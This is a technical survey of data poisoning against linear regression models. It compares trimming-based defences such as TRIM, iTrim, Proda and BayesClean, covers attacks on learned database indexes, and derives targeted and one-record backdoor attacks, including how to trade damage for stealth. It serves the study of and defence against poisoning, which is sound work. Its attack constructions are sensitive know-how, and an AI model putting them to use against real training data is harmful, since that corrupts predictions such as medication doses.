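Compared with the undefended ridge model, Huber's loss increased MSE by a factor of 3.28, and RONI increased it by 18%. The inlier explanation accounts for a defence that fails to reduce the error, but not for one that increases it. Huber's loss could have increased it by limiting the influence of genuine records, as in the seven-record example, but the paper doesn't report which records it affected. RANSAC reduced the error considerably, but its MSE was still well above TRIM's.

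Jagielski and colleagues left the method by Chen and colleagues out of their graphs because its MSEs were up to 63,087 times those of the undefended models. They attribute these errors to the method's assumptions. They managed to correct for unequal variances among the features but not for correlations, and when features are correlated, the trimmed total for one feature also includes the effects of others. The result shows how much the method depends on its assumptions, but not how it performs when they hold. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues that met the assumptions, with 1,600 genuine records and 4,000 features, the method found the relevant features more reliably than LASSO or a Huber-type method, both of which gave weights close to zero once the outliers passed about 4%.

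The comparison was fair to the older defences in that Jagielski and colleagues tried five threshold values for Huber's loss and five sample sizes for RANSAC, and used the best. However, TRIM had the advantage of being given the exact number of poison records, which a real defender would have to estimate. OptP also doesn't account for defences, so these results don't show how TRIM performs against an attacker who expects trimming.

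## Does trimming hold against later attacks?

In 2018, TRIM had the advantages of a known number of poison records and an attacker who ignored defences. Later studies tested it without either advantage and found trimming much less reliable.

### Guessing the poisoning rate

Müller and colleagues assume an attacker who has a substitute data set but doesn't know what kind of model the defender will train. Unlike StatP's attacker, this one can't query the trained model either. Their attack, Flip, has three steps:

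1. For each record in the substitute data, measure the distance from its response to the farther end of the permitted range.
2. Select the records with the largest distances, as many as the attacker can insert.
3. Keep their features and move each response to the far end of the range.

In the example with five clean records on the line y = 0.25 + 0.5x, an attacker with two records to insert would choose (0, 1) and (1, 0), the same corners as StatP. With many features, StatP and Flip differ. StatP puts its records in corners where few genuine records lie, and a model that can fit curves can fit these records without changing much elsewhere. At a poisoning rate of 10%, StatP raised a neural network's MSE only from 0.051 to 0.055. Flip gives false responses to realistic cases, so its records contradict the genuine ones around them. At a poisoning rate of 4%, Flip doubled the MSE, averaged over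 26 data sets, of most of the seven models that Müller and colleagues tested.

Their medical case uses the warfarin data again. The consortium that collected the data had 59 contributors, so the average contributor supplied 1.7% of the records. A single dishonest contributor could therefore reach a poisoning rate of about 2%. The table shows the mean absolute error (the average size of the residuals) at that rate for five of the seven models.

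| Model | Clean | 2% poison | 2% poison, with iTrim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Huber's loss | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

For ridge regression, the number of patients with a predicted dose within 20% of the correct one fell by 22%. Huber's loss was almost unaffected, although in 2018 using it had more than tripled the damage that OptP did to ridge regression on the house prices. The results probably differ because Flip copies the features of genuine records, while OptP also changes the features to gain leverage, which Huber's loss doesn't limit. The poisoning rate was also much lower with Flip.

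The last column shows iTrim, the defence that Müller and colleagues propose. They had found that TRIM depends heavily on the assumed number of poison records. On three data sets with a true poisoning rate of 4%, the test MSE was lowest when TRIM assumed 4% and rose when it assumed a lower or higher rate.

iTrim runs TRIM several times with increasing assumed rates and records the training loss each time. The loss falls steeply while there is still poison to remove, then levels off. iTrim accepts the first rate at which the loss has fallen by less than a threshold of 0.001 since the previous one. (As printed, this rule selects the rate one step after the loss levels off, so it discards slightly more than necessary, and it discards some records even from clean data.) With both defences told to allow for up to 14% poison, iTrim did better than TRIM, especially when the true rate was far below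 14%.

iTrim still needs a threshold and a maximum rate, and Müller and colleagues tested it only against Flip, at rates of up to 10%. It also depends on the poison records having large residuals. In their tests, each step removed about another 2.7% of the records. If those records had residuals below about 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1, removing them would lower the loss by roughly 0.001 or less. iTrim could then stop at its first step and leave most of the poison in.

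### Many random groups

Wen and colleagues kept the 2018 setting but changed the attacker's objective. Their attack, Nopt, maximises

|L(clean and poison records)/L(clean records) − (n + p)/n|,

where L is the total squared error. With the number of records fixed, this amounts to making the total error on the clean and poison records as large as possible. The 2018 attack maximised only the error on clean records.

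The new objective therefore favors poison records that fit badly themselves. When one record with residual e and leverage h joins a least-squares fit, the total squared error rises by e²/(1 + h), which is largest when the leverage is low, but the damage to the clean predictions increases with leverage up to h = 1. An attacker who follows the new objective may therefore produce poison that does less damage and is easier to trim.

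In tests by Wen and colleagues, Nopt at a 20% poisoning rate produced an MSE between 1.08 and about 4.2 times that of the 2018 attack, depending on the model and data set. But against LASSO on the house price data, their version of the 2018 attack produced an MSE of only 0.085, compared with 0.10 for Nopt. The strongest version in the 2018 paper had reached 0.369 on the same data, so it's doubtful that Nopt is the stronger attack. Wen and colleagues also attribute Nopt's advantage to its effect on the MSE over the training data. If that data included the poison, Nopt would have an advantage by construction.

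Their defence, Proda, addresses TRIM's dependence on a single random start:

1. Draw many small random groups of g records each.
2. Fit a line to each group.
3. For each line, find the n records closest to it and fit a new line to them.
4. Keep the set of n records with the lowest MSE.

Proda works if at least one group contains no poison. At a poisoning rate of q, a group is clean with probability of about (1 − q)ᵍ. To keep the chance of having no clean group below 1 in 100,000, the defender needs

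ln(0.00001)/ln(1 − (1 − q)ᵍ)

groups. At a rate of 20%, that means 38 groups of six records, but about 807,000 groups of 50. A group must also have at least d + 1 records to determine a model with d features. The full house-price model has 275 features, so it would need groups of at least 276 records, and more than 10²⁷ of them.

Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the first three to eight features of each data set when they tested defences. They estimate TRIM's average running time at 0.021 seconds, compared with 807 seconds for Proda with groups of 50. They still describe Proda as faster, because TRIM might have to try an exponential number of subsets in the worst case. With small groups, Proda was fast but generally removed poison less effectively than TRIM.

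Proda also needs the poisoning rate. The next table shows the MSEs that Wen and colleagues report for LASSO when the true rate was 20%.

| Data | Clean | Proda assumes 10% | Proda assumes 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Houses | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Health | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| Bike hire | 0.015 | 0.068 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |

Underestimating the rate left the error at 1.8 to 4.5 times its clean value. The errors in the last column are too low to come from predictions on new data. An MSE of 10⁻¹⁹ is a perfect fit apart from rounding, so these figures probably measure how well the model fits the records that Proda kept. A defence that keeps the records closest to a line will always do well on that measure.

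### Trading damage for stealth

The attacks so far either ignore the risk of detection or limit it only by keeping values in a permitted range. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a real attacker would care about it more, because a defender who notices the poison may throw away the whole training set. Their attacker chooses poison records to maximise

s × (error on validation data) − (1 − s) × R,

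where R is the risk of detection and s, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. (They call this weight α, which here already denotes the ratio of poison to clean records.) With s = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with s = 0.1 mostly about stealth.

The obvious choice for R is the poison's squared distance from the clean line, but this pulls the records onto the line, where they do no harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead draw two lines parallel to the clean one, at a distance of σ above and below it, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean residuals. They calculate the poison's loss relative to each line and multiply the two. For a single record at distance u from the clean line, this gives

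R = (u² − σ²)²/4.

The risk is zero at u = σ and u = −σ, and grows quickly beyond these bounds. (The paper describes the function as penalising points near them, but the formula does the opposite.) The stealthiest poison record is therefore about as far from the clean line as a typical genuine record. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 32% of genuine records are further away.

Keeping poison records close to the clean line limits the damage they can do. As derived earlier, poison can raise the least-squares error on the clean training records by at most α times the largest squared residual under the clean model. If every poison record is within σ of the clean line, a poisoning rate of 20% can raise that error by at most a quarter of σ², or about 25% of the clean MSE. By contrast, OptP raised the test MSE of ridge regression to 60 times the clean level. A stealthy attacker can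 choose a value of s between these extremes, or add more records.

The two parts of the objective can differ so much in size that one almost entirely determines the outcome. In an early synthetic test, the poison jumped from far outside the clean data to well inside it when s fell from 1 to 0.6. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues made this change gradual by dividing each part by a reference value. They also replaced the exact gradient calculation of 2018 with an approximation, in which they train the model for 30 to 100 steps and work backwards through them to find the effect of each false value. The approximation also works for neural networks.

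The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so they have to get past all the defences with a single attack that isn't adapted to any of them.

### Why trimming fails beyond a certain poisoning rate

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested where TRIM breaks down by generating points around the line y = 0.8x with a noise level of 1.2, then adding poison. Although they gave TRIM the exact number of poison records, it began to miss some of them at a poisoning rate of around 24%. They believe the poison had by then pulled the regression line so far that the genuine records no longer fitted it better than the poison did, but they leave testing this explanation to future work.

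The earlier example with 1,000 clean records, 200 at each of five positions on the line y = 0.25 + 0.5x, shows how this can happen. The attacker adds m copies of (1, 0), each with a leverage of 0.003 relative to the clean records. After the fit, each copy has a residual of size 0.75/(1 + 0.003m), and each genuine record at x = 1 has a residual of size 0.75 × 0.003m/(1 + 0.003m). The genuine records have the larger residuals once 0.003m exceeds 1, which requires more than 333 copies, or a poisoning rate above 25%.

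| | 300 copies | 400 copies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poisoning rate | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Residual of each copy | −0.395 | −0.341 |
| Residual of genuine records at x = 1 | 0.355 | 0.409 |
| Slope with no defence | 0.026 | −0.045 |
| Slope after one round of trimming | 0.5 | −0.1 |

TRIM's random starting subset contains, on average, the same share of poison as the whole data set, so its first line is close to the undefended one. With 300 copies, the poison has the largest residuals, so TRIM removes all of it and recovers the clean line. With 400, TRIM first removes all 200 genuine records at x = 1 and then only half of the poison. The new line is worse than the undefended one. The genuine records at x = 1 now have the largest residual, 0.45, so TRIM leaves them out again in the next round.

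The 25% and 24% figures are close only by coincidence, because the threshold depends on the poison's leverage and not on how extreme the false response is. If the copies were at (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), every residual would be a third as large, but the crossover would still come at 333 copies.

In this example, the 1,000 genuine records are still the best subset, since they fit a line exactly, but TRIM fails to find them from a bad start. Proda would succeed, because it needs only one small group of clean records. If the genuine records are noisy and the poison lies within σ of the clean line, however, swapping some of the noisier genuine records for poison can lower the subset's loss. Even a search that found the best subset would then leave poison in the training data.

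### When a defence does worse than no defence

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested their attack on four real data sets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use. The training sets had between 253 and 9,868 records, and the poison replaced up to 45% of the records. The results are averages over ten random splits. They scored each defence by the percentage by which it lowered the test error compared with no defence. A negative score means that the defence raised the error.

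The tests covered TRIM, Huber's loss and SEVER, a defence that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019. SEVER calculates how strongly each record pulls on each of the model's parameters, finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, and scores records by how far their pulls are from the average in that direction. For a linear model, a record's pull is its residual times its features, so SEVER accounts for leverage, unlike TRIM.

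Against the least stealthy attack (s = 1), some defences helped only at poisoning rates below about 15% and increased the error at higher rates. Against the stealthiest attack (s = 0.1), most defences increased the error. Huber's loss performed poorly on every data set except appliances. The defences generally did even worse on neural networks.

The settings may explain some of these failures. TRIM and SEVER have a setting for how many records to reject, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set this to 40% at every poisoning rate. At a rate of 10%, even a defence that found all the poison would discard a third of the genuine records. The stealthiest attack does limited damage, so discarding good data may partly explain a negative score. This can't explain the failures near 40%, where the setting was about right. It also doesn't apply to Huber's loss, for which the researchers tried a range of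 settings.

A separate synthetic example shows that TRIM can fail without an elaborate attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues limited how extreme the poison values could be. TRIM rejected several genuine records and none of the poison, and its line ended up further from the line fitted to clean data than the line fitted with no defense.

These results contradict the broad conclusion that trimming gives nearly complete protection against poisoning. They are consistent with the 2018 measurements, which Jagielski and colleagues made under easier conditions and at poisoning rates of at most 20%. The theorem about TRIM also still holds, but it applies only to the best subset, which TRIM never finds in the example with 400 copies.

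### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need a preset number of records to reject. BayesClean uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a predicted value μ for each record together with a standard deviation σ* that expresses the uncertainty. The variance has two parts:

σ*² = noise in the responses + uncertainty about the weights.

With more clean data, the second part shrinks towards zero. The model estimates the first part from the residuals, so poison that conflicts with the genuine records increases it. BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 standard deviations of their predicted values, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5, and rejects those further away. In the experiments, it also removed the flagged records, so it kept only those within 0.5 standard deviations.

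At low poisoning rates and with s = 1, BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences. It beat most of them once the rate passed 20–30%, including against stealthy attacks, and its benefit sometimes grew with the rate. DUTI was the only other defence that did well at high rates, but it requires a small set of trusted records and performed poorly on the Boston data.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The competing defences used the fixed 40% setting. Proda needs groups with more records than the data set has features, but to save time it ran with groups of five on data sets with 13 to 88 features. Its poor results therefore show little about how well Proda works as Wen and colleagues designed it.

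BayesClean's settings also determine roughly how much it removes. If clean residuals follow a normal distribution, only about 38% of them lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so the defence would discard most of a clean data set. The printed rule, which accepts a record if |y| ≤ |μ + 0.5σ*|, doesn't describe a range around the prediction. With μ = −2 and σ* = 1, it would reject a response of −2, which equals the prediction. The description in words suggests that the intended rule is |y − μ| ≤ 0.5σ*.

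No theorem bounds the damage from poison that gets past BayesClean, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could keep the poison within the inner limit and add more records to make up for the reduced damage. They also rescaled the data using the mean and standard deviation of the clean records, which a real defender wouldn't have, and left it to future work to study how poison affects this step.

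### Are poisoning rates above 20% realistic?

BayesClean's main advantage is at high poisoning rates, so its practical value depends partly on whether attackers can reach those rates. Wen and colleagues accept the 2018 limit of 20% and recommend that a defender who doesn't know the rate assume 20%. They also suggest treating every record from an outside source as possibly false. If outsiders supply 5% of the data, for example, they can't poison more than 5% of it.

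The warfarin data support a low limit on the share of poisoned data in at least one setting. With 59 contributors, an attacker would need about 12 average ones to control 20% of the data. Recruiting that many hospitals or research groups without anyone noticing would be hard.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead have in mind industrial sensors that share a weakness. An attacker also has reason to use many of them because small changes to many records can do as much damage as large changes to a few, with less risk of detection. This argument is plausible for networks of devices, but three of the four data sets they use, on loans, heart disease and house prices, don't obviously come from such networks.

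Neither side cites measurements of poisoning rates in real attacks. One of the 2018 arguments for the limit is that learning an accurate model may be impossible at higher rates. That might explain why researchers don't look for a defence at those rates, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from reaching them. Nor is trimming safe whenever the rate is below 20%, because some defences were already doing harm at rates just above 15%, and TRIM can fail at any rate if the defender guesses the number of poison records badly.

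### Databases that must keep every record

Trimming requires that the learner be able to ignore suspicious records. This isn't possible for a learned index, a component that helps a database find stored items. Each item has a key, such as an order number, and the database keeps the keys sorted. The index fits a line with the key as the feature and its rank, or position in the sorted list, as the response. To find an item, the database predicts its rank and searches nearby. Larger prediction errors mean longer searches, so an attack that raises the MSE slows the database down.

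Kornaropoulos and colleagues introduced poisoning attacks on these fitted lines in 2022. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) works out how much damage such attacks can do. The attacker knows all the genuine keys and inserts new ones at unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest genuine keys. The attacker can't freely choose a new key's response, because the response is the key's rank, which depends on its position. But each new key raises the rank of every larger key by one, so the attacker can change the responses of genuine keys without altering the keys themselves.

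Sato and colleagues give an example with seven keys: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The line fitted to their ranks has an MSE of 0.128. The most damaging single addition is 12, which moves the five larger keys up a rank and raises the MSE to 0.298.

Kornaropoulos and colleagues observed that the best single poison key is always next to a genuine one, and Sato and colleagues prove it. Moving a poison key within the gap between two neighbouring keys doesn't change any ranks. As the poison key moves from left to right, the MSE either rises all the way, falls all the way, or falls and then rises. The maximum is at one end of the gap, so the attacker needs to test only the numbers next to genuine keys.

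To add several poison keys, the 2022 attack chooses the best single key at each step. Kornaropoulos and colleagues reported that this matched an exhaustive search on every data set they tried. Sato and colleagues show that it isn't always optimal. In the example, choosing one key at a time adds 12 and then 10, for an MSE of 0.560, but adding 37 and 38 gives 0.602. They also prove that in the best attack, every poison key is next to a genuine key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other poison keys. This reduces the number of combinations enough to find the exact optimum for small data sets.

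For larger ones, they calculate an upper bound on the damage. They let the attacker use the same key more than once and choose the keys after seeing the slope of the line, both of which can only help the attacker. For any given positive slope, the worst attack either puts all the poison on one key or divides it between the smallest and the largest, which leaves few enough cases to check quickly. Over 3,000 test cases, the bound was on average 1.03 times the MSE of the repeated method, and at most 1.25 times, so this simple attack is usually close to the worst possible. When the attacker added 20 keys for every 100 genuine ones, a poisoning rate of 16.7%, lookups took up to 1.6 times as long.

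Trimming would not help in the seven-key example. After the attacker inserts 12, whose true rank is 3, the line predicts a rank of 3.004 for it. The poison key has the smallest residual of all eight, while the genuine keys 11 and 13 have the largest, at about 0.83 and 0.82. A defender who dropped the key with the largest residual would remove 11.

Even a defender who knew that 12 was the poison would gain almost nothing by leaving it out of the fit, because the key would still be in the database and every key above it would still be one rank higher. The MSE on the seven genuine keys is 0.341 whether or not the fit includes 12. Deleting the key would restore the ranks, but a database can't discard an item that a user has stored just because of how well or badly its key fits a line.

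## Can an attacker change one prediction and leave the rest alone?

The attacks used to test trimming were all designed to raise a model's average error. An attacker who wants to harm one warfarin patient has to keep that average low, or the hospital will stop using the model. A linear model uses the same coefficients for every prediction, so if it has few features, changing the prediction for a typical patient also changes the predictions for almost everyone else. But if the target has a feature that no clean record has, a single false record can change the target's prediction and leave the others exactly as they were.

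### Adding the missing condition

The integrity formula by Jagielski and colleagues counts only the damage at the target, but a penalty can supply the missing condition that the other predictions stay the same. Suppose the attacker wants the prediction for features x_t to become t. The attacker then chooses the poison records D_p so as to

minimise (f_p(x_t) − t)² + μM, where θ_p minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ).

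f_p is the poisoned model, f is the clean one, and M is the mean squared change in the predictions on the clean records:

M = (1/n) Σ (f_p(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))².

The number μ sets how much the attacker cares about the other predictions. With μ = 0, the condition disappears again.

The gradient method from 2018 needs little adjustment. The list q of slopes with respect to the parameters becomes

q = 2(f_p(x_t) − t)x_t + (2μ/n) Σ (f_p(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))xᵢ,

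and the attacker moves each false record in the direction that lowers the objective. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The harder question is how small both terms can be at once.

### A limit on precision

Let Δ = θ_p − θ be the change in the coefficients. The prediction at x_t changes by x_t′Δ, and M equals Δ′X′XΔ/n. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects these two quantities. For any vectors u and v, (u′v)² is at most the squared length of u times the squared length of v.

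1. Let u = (X′X)^(−1/2)x_t and v = (X′X)^(1/2)Δ. The two matrix square roots cancel, so u′v = x_t′Δ.
2. The squared length of u is h_t = x_t′(X′X)⁻¹x_t, the leverage of the target. The squared length of v is Δ′X′XΔ, or nM.
3. Therefore

(change at x_t)² ≤ n h_t M.

The derivation makes no assumption about the poison records or the learner, so the limit holds for every attack on any linear model, including ridge regression and LASSO, as long as the clean records make X′X invertible.

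The factor n h_t measures how precisely an attacker can hit a given target. Over the n training records it averages d + 1, the number of coefficients. In the example with five clean records on the line y = 0.25 + 0.5x, there are two coefficients, and the factors are as follows:

| Target x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| n h_t | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

At x = 0.5 the factor is 1, so an attacker can't single out this record: the mean squared change over all five records is at least as large as the squared change at the target. At x = 1 the mean squared change can be as low as a third of the squared change at the target, but the attack still changes the other predictions considerably.

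A false record with the target's own features reaches the limit exactly. By the one-record formula, it shifts the coefficients in the direction (X′X)⁻¹x_t, which makes u and v parallel. The false record (1, 0) from the earlier example lowers the prediction at x = 1 by 0.28125. Its square is 0.0791, three times the mean squared change of 0.0264. In this small model, the record that did the most damage overall is also the most precise way to lower the prediction at x = 1, so the best availability attack is also the best integrity attack on that point.

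The limit also gives the best result for the penalised objective. If the attacker wants to change the prediction by g, the best compromise is a change of

g · n h_t/(n h_t + μ).

When μ = 1, an attacker who wants to lower the prediction by 0.3 should lower it by only 0.225 at x = 1 and by 0.15 at x = 0.5.

### More features make the attack easier

Suppose again that an attacker wants to raise one patient's dose by 20 mg a week without changing the doses of the hospital's other 999 patients. The training data are the records of these 1,000 patients, and the target has average leverage. The attacker adds copies of the target's features with a dose 40 mg above the clean model's prediction. The next table compares a model that uses only age and weight with one that uses 167 features, as many as the 2018 health data, assuming none are redundant.

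| | 2 features | 167 features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficients | 3 | 168 |
| Leverage of the target | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| False records needed | about 333 | 6 |
| Typical change over all patients | 11.5 mg | 1.5 mg |
| Training MSE, clean records (25 before) | 158 | 27.4 |

The attack needs a poisoning rate of 25% in the small model, where it ruins the model for everyone, but only 0.6% in the large one, where it adds 2.4 to the MSE. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the MSE would vary by about 1.1 between groups of 1,000 patients by chance. The hospital might well miss a rise of 2.4, particularly if it had no clean model to compare with.

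The extra features help because they let the model treat the target differently from other patients. Sometimes they perfectly separate a group from everyone else. Suppose ten of the 1,000 patients take a rare drug that interacts with warfarin, and the model has a column with a 1 for those ten and a 0 for the rest. The attacker copies the features of all ten and gives each copy a dose 40 mg above the clean prediction. Least squares then raises the drug column's coefficient by 20 mg and changes no other coefficient.

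This follows from the optimality conditions. When the weight rises by 20 mg, the residual of each genuine patient in the group falls by 20, and the residual of the matching false record is 20. Because the two records have identical features, these amounts cancel in every condition, and the other coefficients' clean values remain optimal. The predictions for the other 990 patients don't change. In NIST's terms, this is subpopulation poisoning. The poisoning rate is 1%, and the MSE on the clean records rises by only 4.

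If only one genuine patient took the drug, a single false record would have the same effect on that patient alone. That patient's leverage is 1, the highest possible for a training record. The factor n h_t therefore equals n, and the limit allows an attack with no side effects.

### A backdoor from one false record

If no clean record has the feature, X′X is no longer invertible and the precision limit doesn't apply. Take the five clean records and add a second feature, z, which is zero in all of them. The attacker inserts one record with x = 1, z = 1 and response 0. Without z, this record would flatten the slope from 0.5 to 0.125. With z, least squares gives

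y = 0.25 + 0.5x − 0.75z.

The weight on z does not affect the errors on the clean records, so the learner can choose any value for it. A weight of −0.75 brings the prediction for the false record to 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0, which matches its response. The total squared error is then zero, and no other coefficient needs to change.

This is a backdoor. Anyone who sets z to 1 lowers the prediction by 0.75, but an input with z = 0 gets exactly the prediction that the clean model would give. The test-set MSE therefore doesn't change if every test record has z = 0. The false record also has a residual of zero, so trimming records with large residuals may not remove it.

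Granziol derives the weight on such a feature in general by splitting the training into two steps. The learner first fits the data, including the poison, without the new feature, and then adds it. If z is the column of values for the new feature, r the list of residuals from the first fit, and z̃ the part of z that a linear combination of the other features can't reproduce, the new weight is

z′r/(z′z̃).

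The other coefficients then adjust to account for the overlap between z and the existing features. In the example, the first fit is the flattened line y = 0.34375 + 0.125x, which leaves the false record with a residual of −0.46875. The record's entry in z̃ is 0.625, so the weight on z is −0.46875/0.625 = −0.75. The adjustment then returns the slope to 0.5 and the constant to 0.25. The weight on the trigger feature fits the false record, so the record no longer distorts the line.

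Granziol checked the formulas on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attacker marked a tenth of the training images with a small square in the lower right corner and labelled them as zeros. A linear regression predicted a score for each digit, and the digit with the highest score was the answer. The weights from the two-step calculation almost matched those from retraining the model on the poisoned data. However, the backdoor also reduced accuracy on clean images, which fell slowly as the share of poisoned training images grew.

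### What a linear backdoor cannot do

One reason for such side effects is that a fixed trigger in a linear model moves every prediction by the same amount. In the example, z = 1 lowers the prediction from 0.75 to 0 at x = 1, but from 0.25 to −0.5 at x = 0. An attacker might instead want the trigger to produce a prediction of 0 for every x, and could try to teach the model this with two false records, one at x = 0 and one at x = 1, both with z = 1 and response 0. Least squares then gives

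y = 0.361 + 0.278x − 0.5z.

The poisoned records have a slope of 0 and the clean records have a slope of 0.5, but the model has only one weight for x, so the fitted slope falls between the two. The predictions on clean inputs change, and those on triggered inputs still range from −0.139 to 0.139.

To get an exact number from a linear regression, the attacker has to adjust the strength of the trigger to the input. With the original backdoor, for instance, lowering the prediction at x = 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.2 requires z = 0.4. This is less of a problem with a classifier, where the attacker only needs the target class to score highest, so one large shift can work for nearly every input.

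Regularisation also causes side effects. With the same penalty as in the earlier example, ridge regression on the clean data gives the line y = 0.375 + 0.25x. The penalty grows with the size of the weight on z, so the model fits the false record partly by tilting the line. The weight on z is −0.333, and the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.167. If the attacker could set z to 10 in the false record, a much smaller weight would be enough, and the slope would fall only to 0.248. But a value of 10 stands out when every other feature lies between 0 and 1.

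Finally, the attacker's chosen feature may vary across the clean records. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of s and no correlation with the other features. If poisoning changes its weight by δ, the typical change in the clean predictions is at least s|δ|, because the other coefficients can't cancel it. A trigger that adds a to the feature changes the prediction by an extra aδ, which is at most a/s times the typical change. A trigger of ten standard deviations, for example, can have at most ten times the effect on its target that the attack has on a typical clean record. A small trigger on such a feature therefore can't change its target's prediction greatly while leaving the clean predictions almost unchanged.

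### One record without access to the data

The attacker in the small example knew that z was always zero. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one false record can be enough even for an attacker who has never seen a clean record. They acknowledge that earlier work also created backdoors with one record, but in the earlier theoretical studies the attacker knew the whole training set or the exact distribution behind it.

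Their attacker knows the number of clean records n, an upper limit R on the length of any clean feature vector, a range from −B to B that contains the model's outputs, the type of model, the learning algorithm and the strength C of the data in the learner's objective:

½‖w‖² + C Σ (w′x − y)².

This is ridge regression without a constant. For regression, the attacker must also be able to query the poisoned model.

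The false record points in a random direction, has length r and carries the highest response, B. To trigger the backdoor on an input x, the attacker adds α times the false record's features, x_p, with

α = (B − f_p(x))/f_p(x_p).

Since the model is linear, the prediction then becomes exactly B. The theorem guarantees that f_p(x_p) is at least B − φ, where φ is a tolerance that the attacker chooses between 0 and 1, provided that

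r > [nτBR + √(n²τ²B²R² + φ(B − φ)/C)]/φ.

Here τ is an upper limit on the absolute cosine of the angle between the false record and any clean one. The limit holds only with high probability because the false record's direction is random. With many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most records, so τ can be small.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the trained model predicts less than B − φ for the false record.
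2. Consider the slope of the learner's objective in the direction of that record. The false record contributes a pull of at least Cφr² towards a higher prediction.
3. The clean records can pull the other way by at most 2CBnτRr, and the penalty by less than B − φ.
4. The pull of the false record grows with r², while the opposing pull of the clean records grows only with r. Above the stated length, the false record wins, so the slope isn't zero and the model can't be at its minimum.

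(The printed gradient leaves out a factor of 2 on the data terms, but the condition on r is still sufficient with the factor restored.)

With 2,000 records and 19 features, τ has to be about 0.8 for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. If φ is a tenth of B, the false record must then be about 32,000 times as long as the longest possible clean record, so any check on the range of the features would catch it.

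The false record can be much shorter if the attacker knows a direction that the clean data don't use and places the record along it, so that its dot product with every clean record is zero. Its length then only has to exceed √((B − φ)/(φC)), regardless of the number of clean records. This threshold is 3 when B = 1, C = 1 and φ = 0.1. Peinemann and colleagues suggest that such directions may exist in images with unused pixels or in tables with a categorical attribute that never changes.

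In this case they also prove that the poisoned and clean models make identical predictions on clean inputs. Any list of weights splits into a part along the false record and a part at right angles to it. The false record determines only the first part, and the clean records determine only the second. The penalty also splits, because the squared lengths of the parts add up, so the learner in effect solves two independent problems.

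This condition is stricter than the one in the two-feature example, where the false record had x = 1 and overlapped with the clean data. With that overlap, the attack can leave the other predictions unchanged under ordinary least squares but not under ridge regression, as the slope of 0.167 showed. A false record that meets the stricter condition may look odd, because it has to be zero in every direction that the clean data span.

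### The Parkinson's and abalone tests

Peinemann and colleagues tested the regression attack on two data sets with about 2,000 training records each. One is for predicting the motor impairment of patients with Parkinson's disease from 19 voice measurements and other attributes. The other is for predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from eight attributes. They trained ridge models with C = 1 and averaged the results over ten random splits.

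One false record was enough to plant the backdoor in both models. For the Parkinson's data, the attack worked even when the false record was no longer than the longest genuine one, which is far shorter than the theory requires. The paper doesn't report this result for the Abalone data. The poison didn't significantly raise the error on clean test records, though the paper reports a modest loss of performance in some of its experiments, which covered classifiers as well as regression models.

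The attack became less accurate as the attacker's access to the poisoned model decreased. Of the three attackers compared, one could query the model freely, another could query it only once, for the false record, and the third had no access and used the known responses in place of predictions. A longer false record helped because the model's prediction for it came closer to the response the attacker had assigned.

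The perfect result for the attacker with free queries is limited evidence that the backdoor works, because anyone who can query a linear model and add any amount of a feature with a non-zero weight can produce any prediction, even if the model is clean. The poison makes the trigger shorter and its effect predictable. Under the theorem, α is at most 2B/(B − φ), which is slightly above 2 when φ is small. The fairest measures of the backdoor are therefore how well it works without queries and how much larger the trigger would have to be on a clean model.

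For clean data that do use the poison direction, Peinemann and colleagues offer a bound on the damage to clean predictions:

risk on clean data ≤ risk on the poisoned distribution/(1 − 1/n).

Both sides of the bound refer to the poisoned model, and the risk is that model's expected distance from the best possible predictor for that distribution. If the false record distorted the fit, the right side would rise too, so the bound doesn't rule out serious damage. The measurements on the two data sets are better evidence that the damage was small.

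Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether defences could detect the attack, leaving that to future work. They show that one record can be enough, but a defender who looks for unusual feature values might still find it.

### Changing one coefficient

An attacker may want to change a coefficient instead of a prediction, as in Mei and Zhu's lake example. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) derives the best single false record for this, with the combined length of its features and response limited to a budget η. By the one-record formula, the change in the chosen coefficient i is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the record's values. Such a ratio can have local optima that trap a gradient search, so the paper turns the problem into one about the eigenvalues of a matrix. The matrix has exactly one negative and one positive eigenvalue.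 The eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue gives the record that lowers the coefficient most, and the eigenvector for the positive one gives the record that raises it most. Unlike OptP, this method finds the true optimum, and it needs only a small change for ridge regression.

Such a record usually changes the other coefficients too. Li and colleagues therefore also consider an attacker who minimises

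½ × (sum of squared changes in the other coefficients) + (λ/2) × (coefficient i)².

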